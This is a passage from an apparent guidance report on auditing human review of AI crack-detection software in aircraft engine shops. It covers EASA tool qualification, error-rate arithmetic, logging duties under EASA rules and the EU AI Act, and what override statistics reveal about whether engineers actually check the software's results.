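| Competence | Can this engineer find cracks without help, and say where the software performs badly? | The engineer has recently passed a practical test on unmarked images and trained on the current version of the software. |
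| Power to refuse | If the engineer rejects the result at four in the morning, does the engine stay in the shop? | In a demonstration, a rejection blocks the engine's release without anyone else's approval. |
| Freedom from penalty | What happened to the last engineer who delayed an engine over a doubt that proved unfounded? | Past cases and private interviews show no punishment, and the shop's performance targets don't count such delays against engineers. |

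Kirwan recommends that users have an overview of the system's safety that the AI has not filtered. In the shop, users would need access to the original photographs, not just a report of the images the software flags as suspicious.

The time allowance also has to be long enough when a shift goes badly. EASA suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. If careful examination takes 20 seconds an image, the 80 images for one engine take almost 27 minutes. An engineer with three engines to inspect needs 80 minutes, not counting time to retake photographs or deal with a software failure. The auditor should compare that figure with the roster for a night when someone was ill.

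EASA wants organisations to adapt their training to AI and ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of it (concept paper, provisions ORG-07 and ORG-08). The agency would also extend awareness training to senior managers, instructors, examiners and the regulator's inspectors. Kirwan, however, considers it a poor strategy to train people to operate a badly designed system, and points out that future pilots may never have flown without AI support. Such pilots would have no experience of their own to compare with its advice. Engineers who join the shop after the software is introduced could have the same problem.

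A person's power to refuse an AI's recommendation often depends on colleagues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control as an example of human oversight. Teams of controllers each manage a sector of airspace and must hand aircraft over safely to each other. A controller may have the authority to reject a suggested route but still need the controllers of the next sector to accept a different one. In the engine shop, the engineer may need a planner to find a replacement engine, so the auditor should check that someone on the night shift can find one.

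Penalties for rejecting the software's result are harder to find because few companies write them down. An engineer who raises a false alarm delays an engine and everyone notices, while a missed crack may not come to light for months. The engineer therefore has a personal reason to accept the software's result even if the shop has no policy against rejecting it. An auditor could look at who gets overtime, promotion or awkward questions from a manager after a delay.

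Under aviation's principle of just culture, organisations should learn from people's mistakes and not punish them, unless someone was reckless or meant to cause harm. EU law has included the principle since 2014. Kirwan warns that AI could put staff in a double bind. After an accident, a court might ask people who followed the AI why they didn't see that it was wrong, and ask people who rejected it why they ignored good advice. An employer can promise its engineers fair treatment at work, but it can't guarantee how a court will treat them. Kirwan suggests working through hypothetical cases in advance to see how the legal arguments would run.

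The software may add to the fear of blame. The guidance on HF-28 recommends that systems log users' errors so that developers can improve the design, but a manager could use the same log to discipline an engineer. The auditor should ask who can read the log and for what purpose, and whether the engineers know this.

Meeting all five conditions only makes a review possible, but if any is missing, the shop has little reason to rely on the engineer to catch the software's errors.

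### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

A shop can also change the order of the work so that the engineer first examines all 80 images without any marks and records a verdict on each blade. The software then reveals its results. Where the two disagree, the engineer looks again and records a final decision with a reason. The system has to withhold its results until the engineer has finished, and keep the first verdicts unchanged.

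EASA's guidance on HF-08 describes a similar form of collaboration, in which the person and the system work separately and share their solutions when ready. It does not require the person to finish first, and it concerns systems at Level 2B. But the idea suits a Level 1B inspection tool well, because the engineer cannot take the absence of a software flag as a sign that a blade is sound. It also helps the auditor, who knows which image to examine if an engineer reports a crack and then withdraws the report after seeing the software's clean result.

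The main drawback is that inspections take longer. At 20 seconds an image, the engineer needs about 17 minutes more per engine than the ten-minute allowance, or some 83 hours a year for 300 engines. Writing up verdicts and resolving disagreements would add to this. However, if the shop already relies on the engineer to search every image, it should have been allowing for most of those hours anyway. The shop also gives up the chance to use the software to shorten the search. The software becomes a second reader that may find more cracks but will not halve inspection times.

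The method doesn't guarantee an independent judgement either. A tired engineer can enter "no crack" 80 times and rely on the software to find the cracks. Another may stick to a first verdict and reject a correct mark from the software. The shop could require a second engineer to look whenever the first engineer or the software reports a crack, though this would lead to more false alarms. EASA's guidance gives no measurements of the benefit, so a shop that adopts this order of work should check whether its engineers find more of the cracks that the software misses.

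A less time-consuming version withholds the software's results for one engine in ten, which would take about eight extra hours a year. It would help engineers stay skilled at finding cracks and test whether they can still do it unaided. But they would know when the results were missing and might take more care, so their performance on those engines would be a less reliable guide to their performance on the other nine.

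A flight crew may not have time for this. COMBI, another HAIKU prototype, helps a crew find a new destination when bad weather closes both the original airport and the planned alternative. Finding one can take pilots 12 to 15 minutes, according to Kirwan, while COMBI suggests up to three in less than a minute. If the crew had to choose an airport before seeing the suggestions, they would lose nearly all the time the system saves. They could instead agree beforehand on what would rule an airport out, such as a runway that is too short, and check each suggestion against that.

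## When a human check may replace assurance of the tool

An engine shop whose engineers search every image before they see the software's results needs about 83 extra hours of work a year, but it may not have to prove that the software is reliable. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA proposed a risk-based test, specific to each area of aviation, for deciding which AI tools need qualification. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

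The shop can therefore justify using the software by showing either that the software seldom misses a crack or that its engineers find the cracks the software misses.

### The rule for software tools

EASA's principle closely follows a rule in DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft. Developers must qualify a tool they use to write, translate or test code if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step in the standard and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify it. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), EASA's guidance on aircraft software, allows developers to use both standards to show compliance or propose another method that is equally safe.

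How much evidence a tool needs depends on what an error in it could do. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) sets out the three criteria in DO-178C. These criteria lead to five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. DO-178C doesn't cover a workshop's inspection equipment, so the last column is only an analogy.

| What an error in the tool could do | Level required | Comparable tool in an engine shop |
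|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 to TQL-4, depending on how critical the software is | Software that sets how much metal a machine grinds off a damaged blade |
| Miss an error, when the developer also uses the tool's result to drop or reduce another step | TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software, TQL-5 for the next two | Crack-detection software whose clean report lets the shop skip a later ultrasonic inspection |
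| Miss an error, with no effect on other steps | TQL-5 | Crack-detection software whose clean report replaces only the search of the images |

A tool must meet 76 objectives at TQL-1 but only 14 at TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper from users of the standards. Most tools are at TQL-5, where the developer needs no evidence of how the tool was built.

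That may be too little for machine learning, because a model's behaviour depends on the data it learned from. An authority would probably also want to know about the training images. Standards bodies are working on the problem. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI* (2026), a presentation about safety standards, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026.

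Aviation projects routinely use tools that nobody has qualified. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives the example of a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run. Developers test the finished software by running it and comparing what happens with what should happen. These tests also verify the compiler's output, and they don't depend on how much the tester trusts the compiler. An engineer who reads a crack-detection report has no such test, so the engineer's check can depend on trust in the tool.

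### What "fully" and "independently" require

Full verification has to cover every output, so checking a sample of engines would not be enough. The depth required depends on the kind of error the tool could make. The developer can verify what the tool produced if the tool could insert an error. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, verification must also confirm the activity that the tool automates when the tool could miss an error. In the engine shop, that activity is the search for cracks, including on blades the software left unmarked.

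This leaves little room to save time. If inspection times halved after the software arrived, an auditor should ask which part of the search the engineers stopped doing. The explanation may be harmless, such as faster report writing.

"Independently" is harder to interpret. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA defines independence in two relevant ways. In assurance work, it means separating responsibilities so that an evaluation is objective. For example, the developer of a requirement should not be the only person to validate it. In safety assessment, it means making it unlikely that one cause will produce the same error in two places. An engineer who had no part in developing the software easily meets the first definition, but may not meet the second after reading the software's "no cracks" result, because the engineer can then repeat its mistake. Even very experienced radiologists did much worse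 after seeing a wrong suggestion.

Some checks work even when the checker has already seen the answer. The guidance in DO-330 compares independent checking to algebra, where a person solves an equation by one method and checks the solution by another. Someone who substitutes x = 3 into the equation has to know the answer first, but this does no harm because the two sides match only if the answer is right. A clean report on 80 blades can't be checked by substitution, so the engineer has to search for defects again, already knowing that the software found none.

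For a visual search, a shop could support the word "independently" in either of two ways. It could have the engineers record their verdicts before they see the software's, or it could let them see the software's results first and measure how often they still find the cracks the software missed. The second approach measures how well the check works but doesn't make it independent, so the shop should claim only the protection it has measured.

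### How many errors get through

The effect of a review depends on three quantities. The machine error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong. The review share, r, is the share of outputs that people actually review. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch when they review them. Reviewers therefore catch p × r × d of all outputs, and the share that is wrong and gets through is:

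p − (p × r × d) = p × (1 − r × d)

Suppose the software gives a wrong result for 2 percent of engines, each wrong result is one missed crack, and engineers catch 80 percent of the misses they review.

| Engines reviewed | Wrong results that get through | In a year of 300 engines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2% × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4% | 1.2 |
| Half | 2% × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2% | 3.6 |
| None | 2% | 6 |

Skipping half the reviews triples the number of errors that get through. Better engineers can't make up for this, because even if they caught every error in the half of the engines they reviewed, 1 percent of all results would still be wrong.

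The calculation assumes that engineers are as likely to review a wrong output as a right one. If they open only the images that the software has marked, they will review none of the cracks it missed, however many images they open. An auditor should therefore work out r separately for images the software did not mark. The shop can also catch more mistakes by giving extra attention to dirty or badly lit blades, if the software makes most of its mistakes on those.

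The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers add. With p at 2 percent and d at 0.8, reviewers who check every output will fix errors in 1.6 percent of them. If they also wrongly change more than about 1.6 percent of the correct outputs, the total number of wrong decisions rises. An engine shop might accept that increase, because replacing a sound blade wastes money while passing a cracked one endangers an aircraft. A court that uses software to help decide whom to detain can't treat either wrongful detention or wrongful release as a minor error.

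### Errors that people and machines share

The detection rate has to come from the machine's own errors. Engineers who are good at finding cracks in general may be much worse at finding the ones that the software missed, because those tend to be the difficult ones. Suppose there are 1,000 cracks, most of them plain and some of them faint:

| Cracks | Total | Engineer finds without software | Software misses | Engineer finds among the misses |
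|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 810 | 10 | 9 |
| Faint | 100 | 30 | 40 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 50 | 21 (42%) |

The engineer's skill at finding each kind of crack does not change, but the detection rate still falls by half because most of the cracks that the software misses are faint. If the software errs on 2 percent of engines, a shop that tested its engineers on ordinary cracks and put 0.84 into the formula would expect 0.32 percent of results to be wrong and uncaught. The true figure would be 1.16 percent.

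In the worst case, the engineer and the software fail on exactly the same blades. Then d is zero, and the full 2 percent gets through even if the engineer studies every image. A blurred photograph could cause this, since both rely on it. The training data could also cause it if the shop's own engineers labelled the images, because the software may have learned to miss what they miss. A second photograph from another angle would help with the blur, and an ultrasonic inspection might help with both problems.

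People and machines can also fail differently. Software might miss a crack that an engineer might see at once, because an odd reflection never appeared in its training images. In that case, d could be higher than the engineer's rate on ordinary cracks. A shop therefore can't assume that d is higher or lower than that rate. It has to test its engineers on cracks that this software has missed, and repeat the test when a new version starts making different mistakes.

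### The case against relying on human review

Some critics think human review is too weak to justify using a doubtful tool. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Green found that the policies relied on people to correct algorithms' mistakes, although most research suggested people could not do so reliably. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode risk scores, but mostly to detain people the tool had recommended for release.

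Green also argues that these policies make bad tools seem acceptable. Officials adopt an algorithm they might otherwise reject, because a person will check it, and then blame that person when it fails. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, despite having previously admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In Green's view, officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it.

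This could happen in an engine shop. Suppose an authority would accept the software without any human check if it were wrong for no more than 0.5 percent of engines. A supplier offers software that is wrong for 2 percent, and the authority accepts it because engineers will review every result. If d is really 0.42, then by the formula 1.16 percent of results will be wrong and still pass review, more than twice the limit for unchecked software.

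*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had also questioned the value of checking individual outputs. They considered it more important to keep someone accountable for the whole process. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in July that it was unrealistic to have a human in the loop for every action of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

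Part of this concern is about speed, since software can trade far faster than a person can review each trade, whereas an engine on a stand can wait for an engineer. But the point about accountability applies to both trading and engine inspection, because the accountable manager, unlike the engineer, can change the software or the staffing. Naming a manager doesn't itself detect cracks, so it helps only if the manager has to show that the arrangement works.

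### What an imperfect review is worth

Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and welfare, where people may disagree about the right decision. Whether an engine blade is cracked is a matter of fact, and a further inspection can often establish it. The engineer can also replace a doubtful blade at little risk to anyone. Wrong overrides are therefore a weaker argument against human review in an engine shop than in a court.

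A weak review still prevents some errors. If engineers find 42 percent of the software's misses, they catch about two and a half of its six misses a year. Removing the engineers because they overlook the rest would let all six through. They may also notice problems the software was never meant to find, such as photographs from the wrong engine.

Green doesn't recommend leaving decisions to algorithms, and accepts that better design could improve human oversight. One promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a tool's errors. Green calls it "an open empirical question" how much oversight can improve.

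Another reply is that human review need not be the only safeguard. In June 2026, members of an industry forum on AI in finance treated it as one of several, alongside auditable records of decisions and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

These are good reasons to keep the engineer's review, but they don't make it full verification. If engineers find 42 percent of missed cracks, the shop's safety case can take credit for only 42 percent. Green proposes a similar rule for government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and submit its justification for public approval. In aviation, the authority could review the justification and ask for the measured detection rate before agreeing that the software needed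 no qualification.

### Other ways to control the errors

Better assurance of the software lowers the error rate, p, for every engine, including those that a tired engineer inspects. In the example, cutting p from 2 percent to 0.5 percent prevents almost as many errors as engineers with a detection rate of 0.8 would catch by reviewing everything.

Qualification applies to a particular version and use of a tool. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a developer can reuse a tool without requalifying it if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment stay the same. If the tool changes, the developer has to analyse which parts of the earlier evidence still hold. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that looks for errors in code, notes that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification. Until someone qualifies the tool,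 developers on certified projects can use it only as an aid whose outputs they check independently. A supplier that updates its crack-detection model every few months would face the same choice between requalifying the model and having its outputs checked independently.

Software could do the checking instead of a person. Pothon describes a project that uses two code generators and a program that compares their output. The developer need not qualify the first generator, even for the most critical software, because the other two programs verify its output. Those two need only TQL-5 if the developer claims credit only for checking the code. A generator used alone would have needed TQL-1. This is Pothon's reading of the standards, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software could not agree on the subject.

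The method depends on the two generators not making the same mistake. For example, they can't share code libraries, and their developers may need to work separately or use different technical approaches. An engine shop would have to apply the same conditions to a second crack-detection model and check that it was trained on different images. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a warning from members of the finance forum in February 2026 that AI systems with different underlying models could still fail together because of their speed, autonomy and shared dependencies. Any cracks that both models miss will also tend to be the hardest to detect, so the engineer's detection rate will probably be even lower.

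The shop can also limit what it uses the software for. It might accept the software's results only for engine types and kinds of damage on which the software has performed well in tests. Or it might let the software add suspected cracks but never clear a blade, so that the engineer still has to search all 80 images. This second limit works only if engineers keep searching as carefully as before. The finance forum also discussed "circuit breakers", preset limits that stop a system automatically. In the shop, a circuit breaker could suspend the software if the share of blades it marked suddenly fell.

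### When the claimed review proves unreliable

Suppose an auditor visits a shop that never qualified its software because, according to its safety case, engineers verify every result. The shop assumed that engineers would catch 80 percent of the software's errors. According to the log, they review only half of the clean results, and in a test they found only 42 percent of the missed cracks in the results they reviewed. If the software errs on 2 percent of engines, about 1.6 percent of results are wrong and go uncorrected, about four times the 0.4 percent implied by the shop's assumption.

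The auditor doesn't have to choose the remedy, only decide whether the shop's plan would work. The shop might restore the review by giving engineers more time and having them record their verdicts before seeing the software's, then retesting them. If their detection rate is still too low, the shop should stop claiming that they verify the software. It would then need to qualify the software or add an independent check, though it could keep the engineers' review as extra protection. A second signature or another training certificate would not be enough without evidence that engineers now find more of the cracks the software misses. Whatever the plan, somebody should recheck the stored images of engines already in service, starting with the images nobody opened.

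Banning the software until the shop has fixed the problem could make inspections worse. In the example with 1,000 cracks, an engineer working alone would miss 160, while the software and engineers reviewing half of its clean results would together miss about 40. An auditor who knew these figures should let the shop keep using the software while it improves the review or qualifies the tool.

The auditor may have only the supplier's word for the software's low miss rate. If the shop can't support that rate with tests on its own engines, its engineers should go back to searching every image themselves, with the software's results hidden until they finish.

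## Records needed to reconstruct a decision

The auditor in that last shop could tell that engineers reviewed only half of the clean results because the software logged which images they opened. If it had logged only the report and the sign-off, the auditor would have had to rely on the shop's own account of what the engineers reviewed.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, defines auditability as the capability to collect and provide the evidence an audit needs about an AI system's operation and use. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditability from explainability, which means making a system's workings understandable to people. An auditor with a log can establish whether an engineer opened the photograph of blade 41 without knowing how the model recognises cracks. Verma and colleagues list the lack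 of effective logging among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI.

### What an outsider needs

Someone who was not in the engine shop that night should be able to work out from the records what the software analysed, what it reported to the engineer, what the engineer did next and what happened to the engine.

| Record | What to keep in the engine shop | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
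| Input | All the original photographs, each matched to a blade, including any that the software discarded | Nobody can check whether a crack was visible. |
| Model version | The exact version and its settings, such as how faint a mark it reports | Nobody can repeat the result or trace the other engines that a faulty version inspected. |
| Output and confidence | The result for each blade and the software's confidence in it | A doubtful "no crack" looks the same as a confident one. |
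| What the screen showed | The screens in order, with any marks and warnings | The auditor may blame the engineer for missing a warning that never appeared. |
| What the engineer opened, and when | The time at which each image opened and closed | A signature after a full search looks the same as a signature after none. |
| Decision and reason | The verdict, any change to it, a short reason and the time of each entry | The auditor can't tell an independent judgement from a copied one. |
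| What happened next | Whether the engine left the shop, and any crack that someone found later | Nobody learns whether the decision was right or whether a rejection took effect. |

Ordinary software logs tend to record what the software did, which is also easier to reconstruct later than the engineer's review. If the shop has kept the photographs, the software version and the settings, a specialist can usually run the software again and get the same result. The shop has to record the engineer's review at the time, because nobody can rerun it.

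Some failures also occur when the person and the machine are both working normally. Suppose an engineer uses software to check images of a blade for cracks. The software puts a grey border around any image it could not analyse, but the engineer thinks the border means "checked". The software flagged the problem correctly and the engineer looked at every screen, yet neither checked those images for cracks. Only a record of what the screen showed and what the engineer did in response would reveal the misunderstanding.

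Benenson, in *Data Provenance Is Not Enough. Regulated Operators Need Decision Provenance*, would record much more, including the options people considered, the time pressure they felt and any disagreement among them. In one example, a captain decides to delay a flight and another is comfortable flying it later. An airline that logs only the delay and the completed flight loses both captains' reasoning. Benenson sells advice on keeping such records. Full records suit rare, contested decisions better than routine ones, because an engineer who had to write a paragraph about each of 80 blades would have less time to look at them. For routine decisions, the software can record openings and times automatically, and the engineer can add a sentence where there was a doubt.

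### EASA's recording objectives

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to build much of this into the system. Under Objective EXP-04, the system should indicate how confident it is in its output, based on actual measurements or a calculation of its uncertainty. Three further objectives require it to monitor itself:

- **EXP-05:** whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which the developer guarantees its performance. This covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution. Each photograph might be bright enough, for example, but if most of this month's are close to the limit, the software is working with a different mix from the one the developer planned for.
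- **EXP-06:** whether its outputs stay within the specified limits on performance.
- **EXP-07:** whether its confidence stays within the specified limits.

Under EXP-08, the system should record the results of all three checks. An auditor could then see that the software assigned low confidence to its result for blade 41, even if the engineer's screen showed only "no crack".

Under EXP-09, the main recording objective, the developer should provide a way to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain how the system behaved and interacted with the end user. EASA distinguishes three uses for this data.

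| Use | Who does it | Purpose | A question it could answer in the engine shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | The organisation that uses the system, as part of its SMS | To assess whether operations are safe and safeguards work | Do engineers open fewer images at night? |
| Continuous safety assessment | The developer | To find unexpected behaviour and problems in how people interact with the system | Has a new camera made the photographs unlike those in the original tests? |
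| Accident or incident investigation | Official safety investigators | To reconstruct events and prevent a recurrence, without establishing who was responsible | What did the software report, and the engineer see, for the blade that broke? |

One recording system can serve all three uses, and it doesn't have to be part of the AI system, but each use requires different data. The developer may want thousands of photographs from many workshops and not need engineers' names. An investigator may need everything about one engine, possibly years after the inspection.

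Three of the five means that EASA proposes for complying with EXP-09 cover when to record, what to record and who can use the data. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue while the system operates (EXP-09-1). For the two kinds of routine monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from the system's expected behaviour, the sequence of inputs and outputs around it, and any long-term trend (EXP-09-2). Authorised users should have timely and complete access to the data and the tools to make it readable (EXP-09-3).

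Investigators should also be able to tell from the data when communication or cooperation between the person and the system deteriorated (EXP-09-4). This may require recording the user's conversations with colleagues, or images of what the user did at the workstation. The storage medium should keep data for long periods without power and, on an aircraft, survive a crash (EXP-09-5).

The software may finish analysing the photographs half an hour before the engineer opens the results. If the developer treats the end of the analysis as the end of operation, recording can stop before the human review starts. EXP-09-2 also concerns deviations in the system's behaviour, and software that produces a correct report has behaved as expected even if the engineer doesn't read it. The main objective does cover interactions with the user, so the shop should ask the developer to confirm that the log includes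 the screen on which engineers view the images.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Three articles of the EU's AI Act cover logs for high-risk systems. Only one of them, Article 12, is in Chapter III, Section 2, the part that Article 108 carries over to aviation rules.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Does it reach aviation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | Indirectly: future aviation rules must take it into account. |
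| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months | Not through Article 108 |
| 26 | Organisation using the system | Monitor the system's operation and keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months | Not through Article 108 |

EASA drafted NPA 2025-07, its proposed AI rules, in response to Section 2. According to Halldale, EASA says the framework will require organisations to keep traceable records to support oversight and investigations.

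A log that recorded only what Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires would leave out much of the human review. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German technology association VDE, the logs must help to detect risks, support the developer's monitoring after sale and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The article specifically requires logs to identify the people who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Crack-detection software could therefore satisfy Article 12 without recording whether an engineer looked at the images or which engineer it was.

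Six months would also be a short time to keep the records of a blade inspection, because a missed crack might not be found until the engine's next workshop visit. Part-145 already requires workshops to keep detailed maintenance records for three years after they release the work. It is unclear whether a log of opened images counts as a maintenance record, so the shop should settle this in its manual before the supplier's system starts deleting old entries.

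Two standards will fill in the technical detail. An ISO/IEC standard provides the specification, and a European companion links it to the AI Act, so that developers who follow it can be presumed to comply. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the ISO/IEC standard had reached its final draft and that the companion had gone out for comment. CEN, the European standards body, plans to publish the companion in May 2027, according to its catalogue entry (*AI trustworthiness framework*).

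The European draft mostly covers the AI system itself. It defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct, from automatic logs, whether the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. However, two of its provisions would be useful to the engine shop. CEN counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event, which could include an image that nobody opened. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the logs must also last until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause.

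The 2025 version of the ISO/IEC draft requires developers to justify which events they log and how accurate their timestamps are, and to specify what happens if the log's memory fills up. Neither standard binds an engine shop, but a shop could write these requirements into its software purchase contract.

### Two records of a blade inspection

The records below are invented. Each describes a night-shift inspection of 80 blades in which the software reported no cracks. In the first shop, engineers examine the images before they see the software's results.

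| | Sound record | Deficient record |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 80 original photographs, each with a blade number. The engineer retook number 63 at 03:22 because it was too dark. | A link to a folder that now contains 78 photographs |
| Model version | Version 4.2, with its sensitivity setting | "Current version" |
| Output and confidence | No crack on any blade. Confidence was lowest for blade 41. | "No defects" |
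| What the screen showed | Images without marks until 03:58, then the software's results | No entry |
| What the engineer opened, and when | All 80 images between 03:29 and 03:57, with 70 seconds on blade 41 | The report at 04:02. The system does not log images. |
| Decision and reason | 03:57: suspected crack on blade 41, other blades sound. 04:01: verdict unchanged after seeing the results, because "the line continues beyond the soot". | 04:03: signed off. Two days later: "All images examined, no cracks seen." |
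| What happened next | The system blocked the engine's release at 04:01. A second inspection at 09:15 confirmed the crack, and the shop replaced the blade. | The engine left at 06:00. Nobody has linked any later inspection to the file. |

An auditor can conclude from the sound record that the engineer had time to examine every image, reached a verdict without the software's help and kept to it when the software disagreed. The rejection also took effect, so the engineer had control that night. The auditor can't conclude that the engineer studied the other 79 images closely, because an image can be open while the engineer is looking elsewhere. The auditor also can't tell from one success how often engineers find the cracks that the software misses.

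The auditor can conclude from the deficient record only that someone using the engineer's account opened the report and signed a minute later. The record doesn't prove that the engineer skipped the images, because the system never logged which images were opened, and the engineer might have searched them all before opening the report. If the system normally logged each image opened and had no entries for this engine, the auditor would have good evidence that nobody opened them in that system.

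That may still be enough for a finding if the workshop's procedures require a record of the review. It is enough to reject a claim that engineers fully verify the software's output, because the workshop has no evidence for that claim. No one can reliably repeat the software's analysis without knowing which version was used. An engineer can search the remaining 78 photographs now, but the workshop will need new photographs of the other two blades.

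### Missing, late and altered entries

Bentley advises auditors to check the override log, but that log leaves out every output that people accepted, so auditors can't tell from an empty log whether engineers reviewed the outputs carefully. The ISO/IEC draft gives errors, inferences (the model's results) and user overrides as examples of log events, and a firm that recorded only those would have the same problem. The firm should also log each acceptance, along with the images the engineer had opened by then. The software can record this without the engineer typing anything.

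An engineer may have a good reason to write an explanation late, such as a more urgent job. The late entry should show when the engineer wrote it, and the original entries should stay unchanged. Even an honest late explanation is weaker evidence than one written during the inspection, because people can misremember. Pilots in one simulator study remembered warning signs that had never appeared. A reason that the software fills in automatically, such as "images examined", is not evidence of a review.

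Somebody could also alter the log. The ISO/IEC draft describes integrity checks as a way to ensure that log data is accurate, complete and free from tampering. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that the system calculates from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes "04:02" to "03:32", the fingerprints of that entry and all later entries no longer match. An administrator with full control of the system could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the shop should regularly send the latest one to someone outside, such as its customer.

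Digital fingerprints can't show that a log entry was true when it was recorded. Two engineers may share a login, or the camera's clock may run seven minutes fast, making a photograph appear to have been taken after the sign-off. An auditor can check for some of these problems by running a trial inspection, opening only three images, and comparing the log with what happened. The auditor can then ask an administrator to try to change one of the logged times.

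### Protecting the people in the log

Engineers may fear that managers will use such a detailed log to discipline them. Aviation has faced a similar problem for decades, because authorities learn about many hazards only when staff report their own mistakes. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. In Europe, the principle of just culture gives similar protection to people who report occurrences. But these protections are for reports people make, so they may not cover a log that software compiles automatically.

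Flight data monitoring is a closer precedent. Airlines routinely analyse data from ordinary flights to find risky patterns, such as unstable approaches. EASA gives it as an example of how an organisation could monitor the way people use an AI system. European rules require these programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. Under the accompanying guidance, managers and crew representatives sign a procedure that covers:

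- who may see the data, and how long the airline keeps it
- how someone can ask a crew for an explanation without exposing their identity
- when the airline may lift confidentiality, for example after gross negligence

The pilots' association ECA opposes any punitive or commercial use of the data that pilots generate around AI, Halldale reports. It would allow other uses only with pilots' specific collective consent, regulatory safeguards and periodic oversight. It also wants a legal agreement that compensates pilots collectively for the continuing value of systems built on their data.

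There is a strong case against using viewing logs to punish people. If engineers expect a manager to question them about short viewing times, they can leave each image open for 20 seconds while they do something else. The log would then look better but be less useful to an auditor.

The demand for consent is harder to accept in full. If the safety case depends on engineers catching the software's errors, the shop has to collect evidence that they do. If the engineers could withdraw their consent, the shop could lose that evidence while the software stayed in use. Consent seems better suited to uses the safety case doesn't need, such as a supplier training its next product on the engineers' corrections. ECA has a fair point about that use, because the corrections contain professional expertise that the supplier would otherwise have to pay for.

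A maintenance shop also can't copy flight data monitoring exactly. An airline can study approaches across thousands of flights without knowing who flew them, but a maintenance sign-off identifies the engineer, and an auditor has to connect it to the review behind it. The shop can still limit who makes that connection. Its managers can follow trends without names, and it can recall an engine for another inspection using only the serial number. Auditors and the authority need names to check authorisations and investigate suspected falsification. Recordings of voices or workstations, which EASA suggests only for investigations, can stay locked unless there is an accident or serious incident.

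Removing names from the log gives engineers little protection in a shop of six, because anyone with the roster can work out who was on duty at four in the morning. They depend more on a written agreement about what managers may do with the log, and on seeing managers keep to it the first time the log shows that an engineer did not open an image.

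## What override rates, review times and samples show

An auditor can learn something about human review even from a log that doesn't name the engineers. If the software sometimes misses cracks and engineers usually find them, the log should contain overrides. The auditor can estimate how many to expect and compare that with the number recorded.

### How many overrides to expect

Suppose again that the software misses a crack in 2 percent of engines (p) and that engineers catch 80 percent of the misses they review (d). If they review 1,000 results, about 20 will be wrong, and the engineers should override about 16 of those:

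1,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 16

Each result then has a 1.6 percent chance of leading to a justified override and a 98.4 percent chance of not doing so. The chance of no justified overrides is 0.984 raised to the power of the number of results. For 1,000 results this is about one in ten million, so a log with no overrides would be almost impossible if the reviews took place as described. For 100 results it is about 20 percent, so a log with no overrides would not be unusual.

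The engine shop inspects 300 engines a year, and there the answer depends heavily on p and d.

| Chance of no justified overrides | 100 results | 300 results | 1,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, d = 0.8 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| p = 2%, d = 0.42 | 43% | 8% | 0.02% |
| p = 0.5%, d = 0.8 | 67% | 30% | 2% |

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing". At the rates in the first row, that is a reasonable conclusion from 1,000 results without an override, but not from 100. A shop that reviews nothing never overrides, so 100 results without an override are five times as likely there as in a shop with good reviews. An auditor who thought beforehand that one shop in ten skipped its reviews should now put the chance that this one does at about 36 percent.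 That justifies checking which images the engineers opened, but it is too weak to support a finding.

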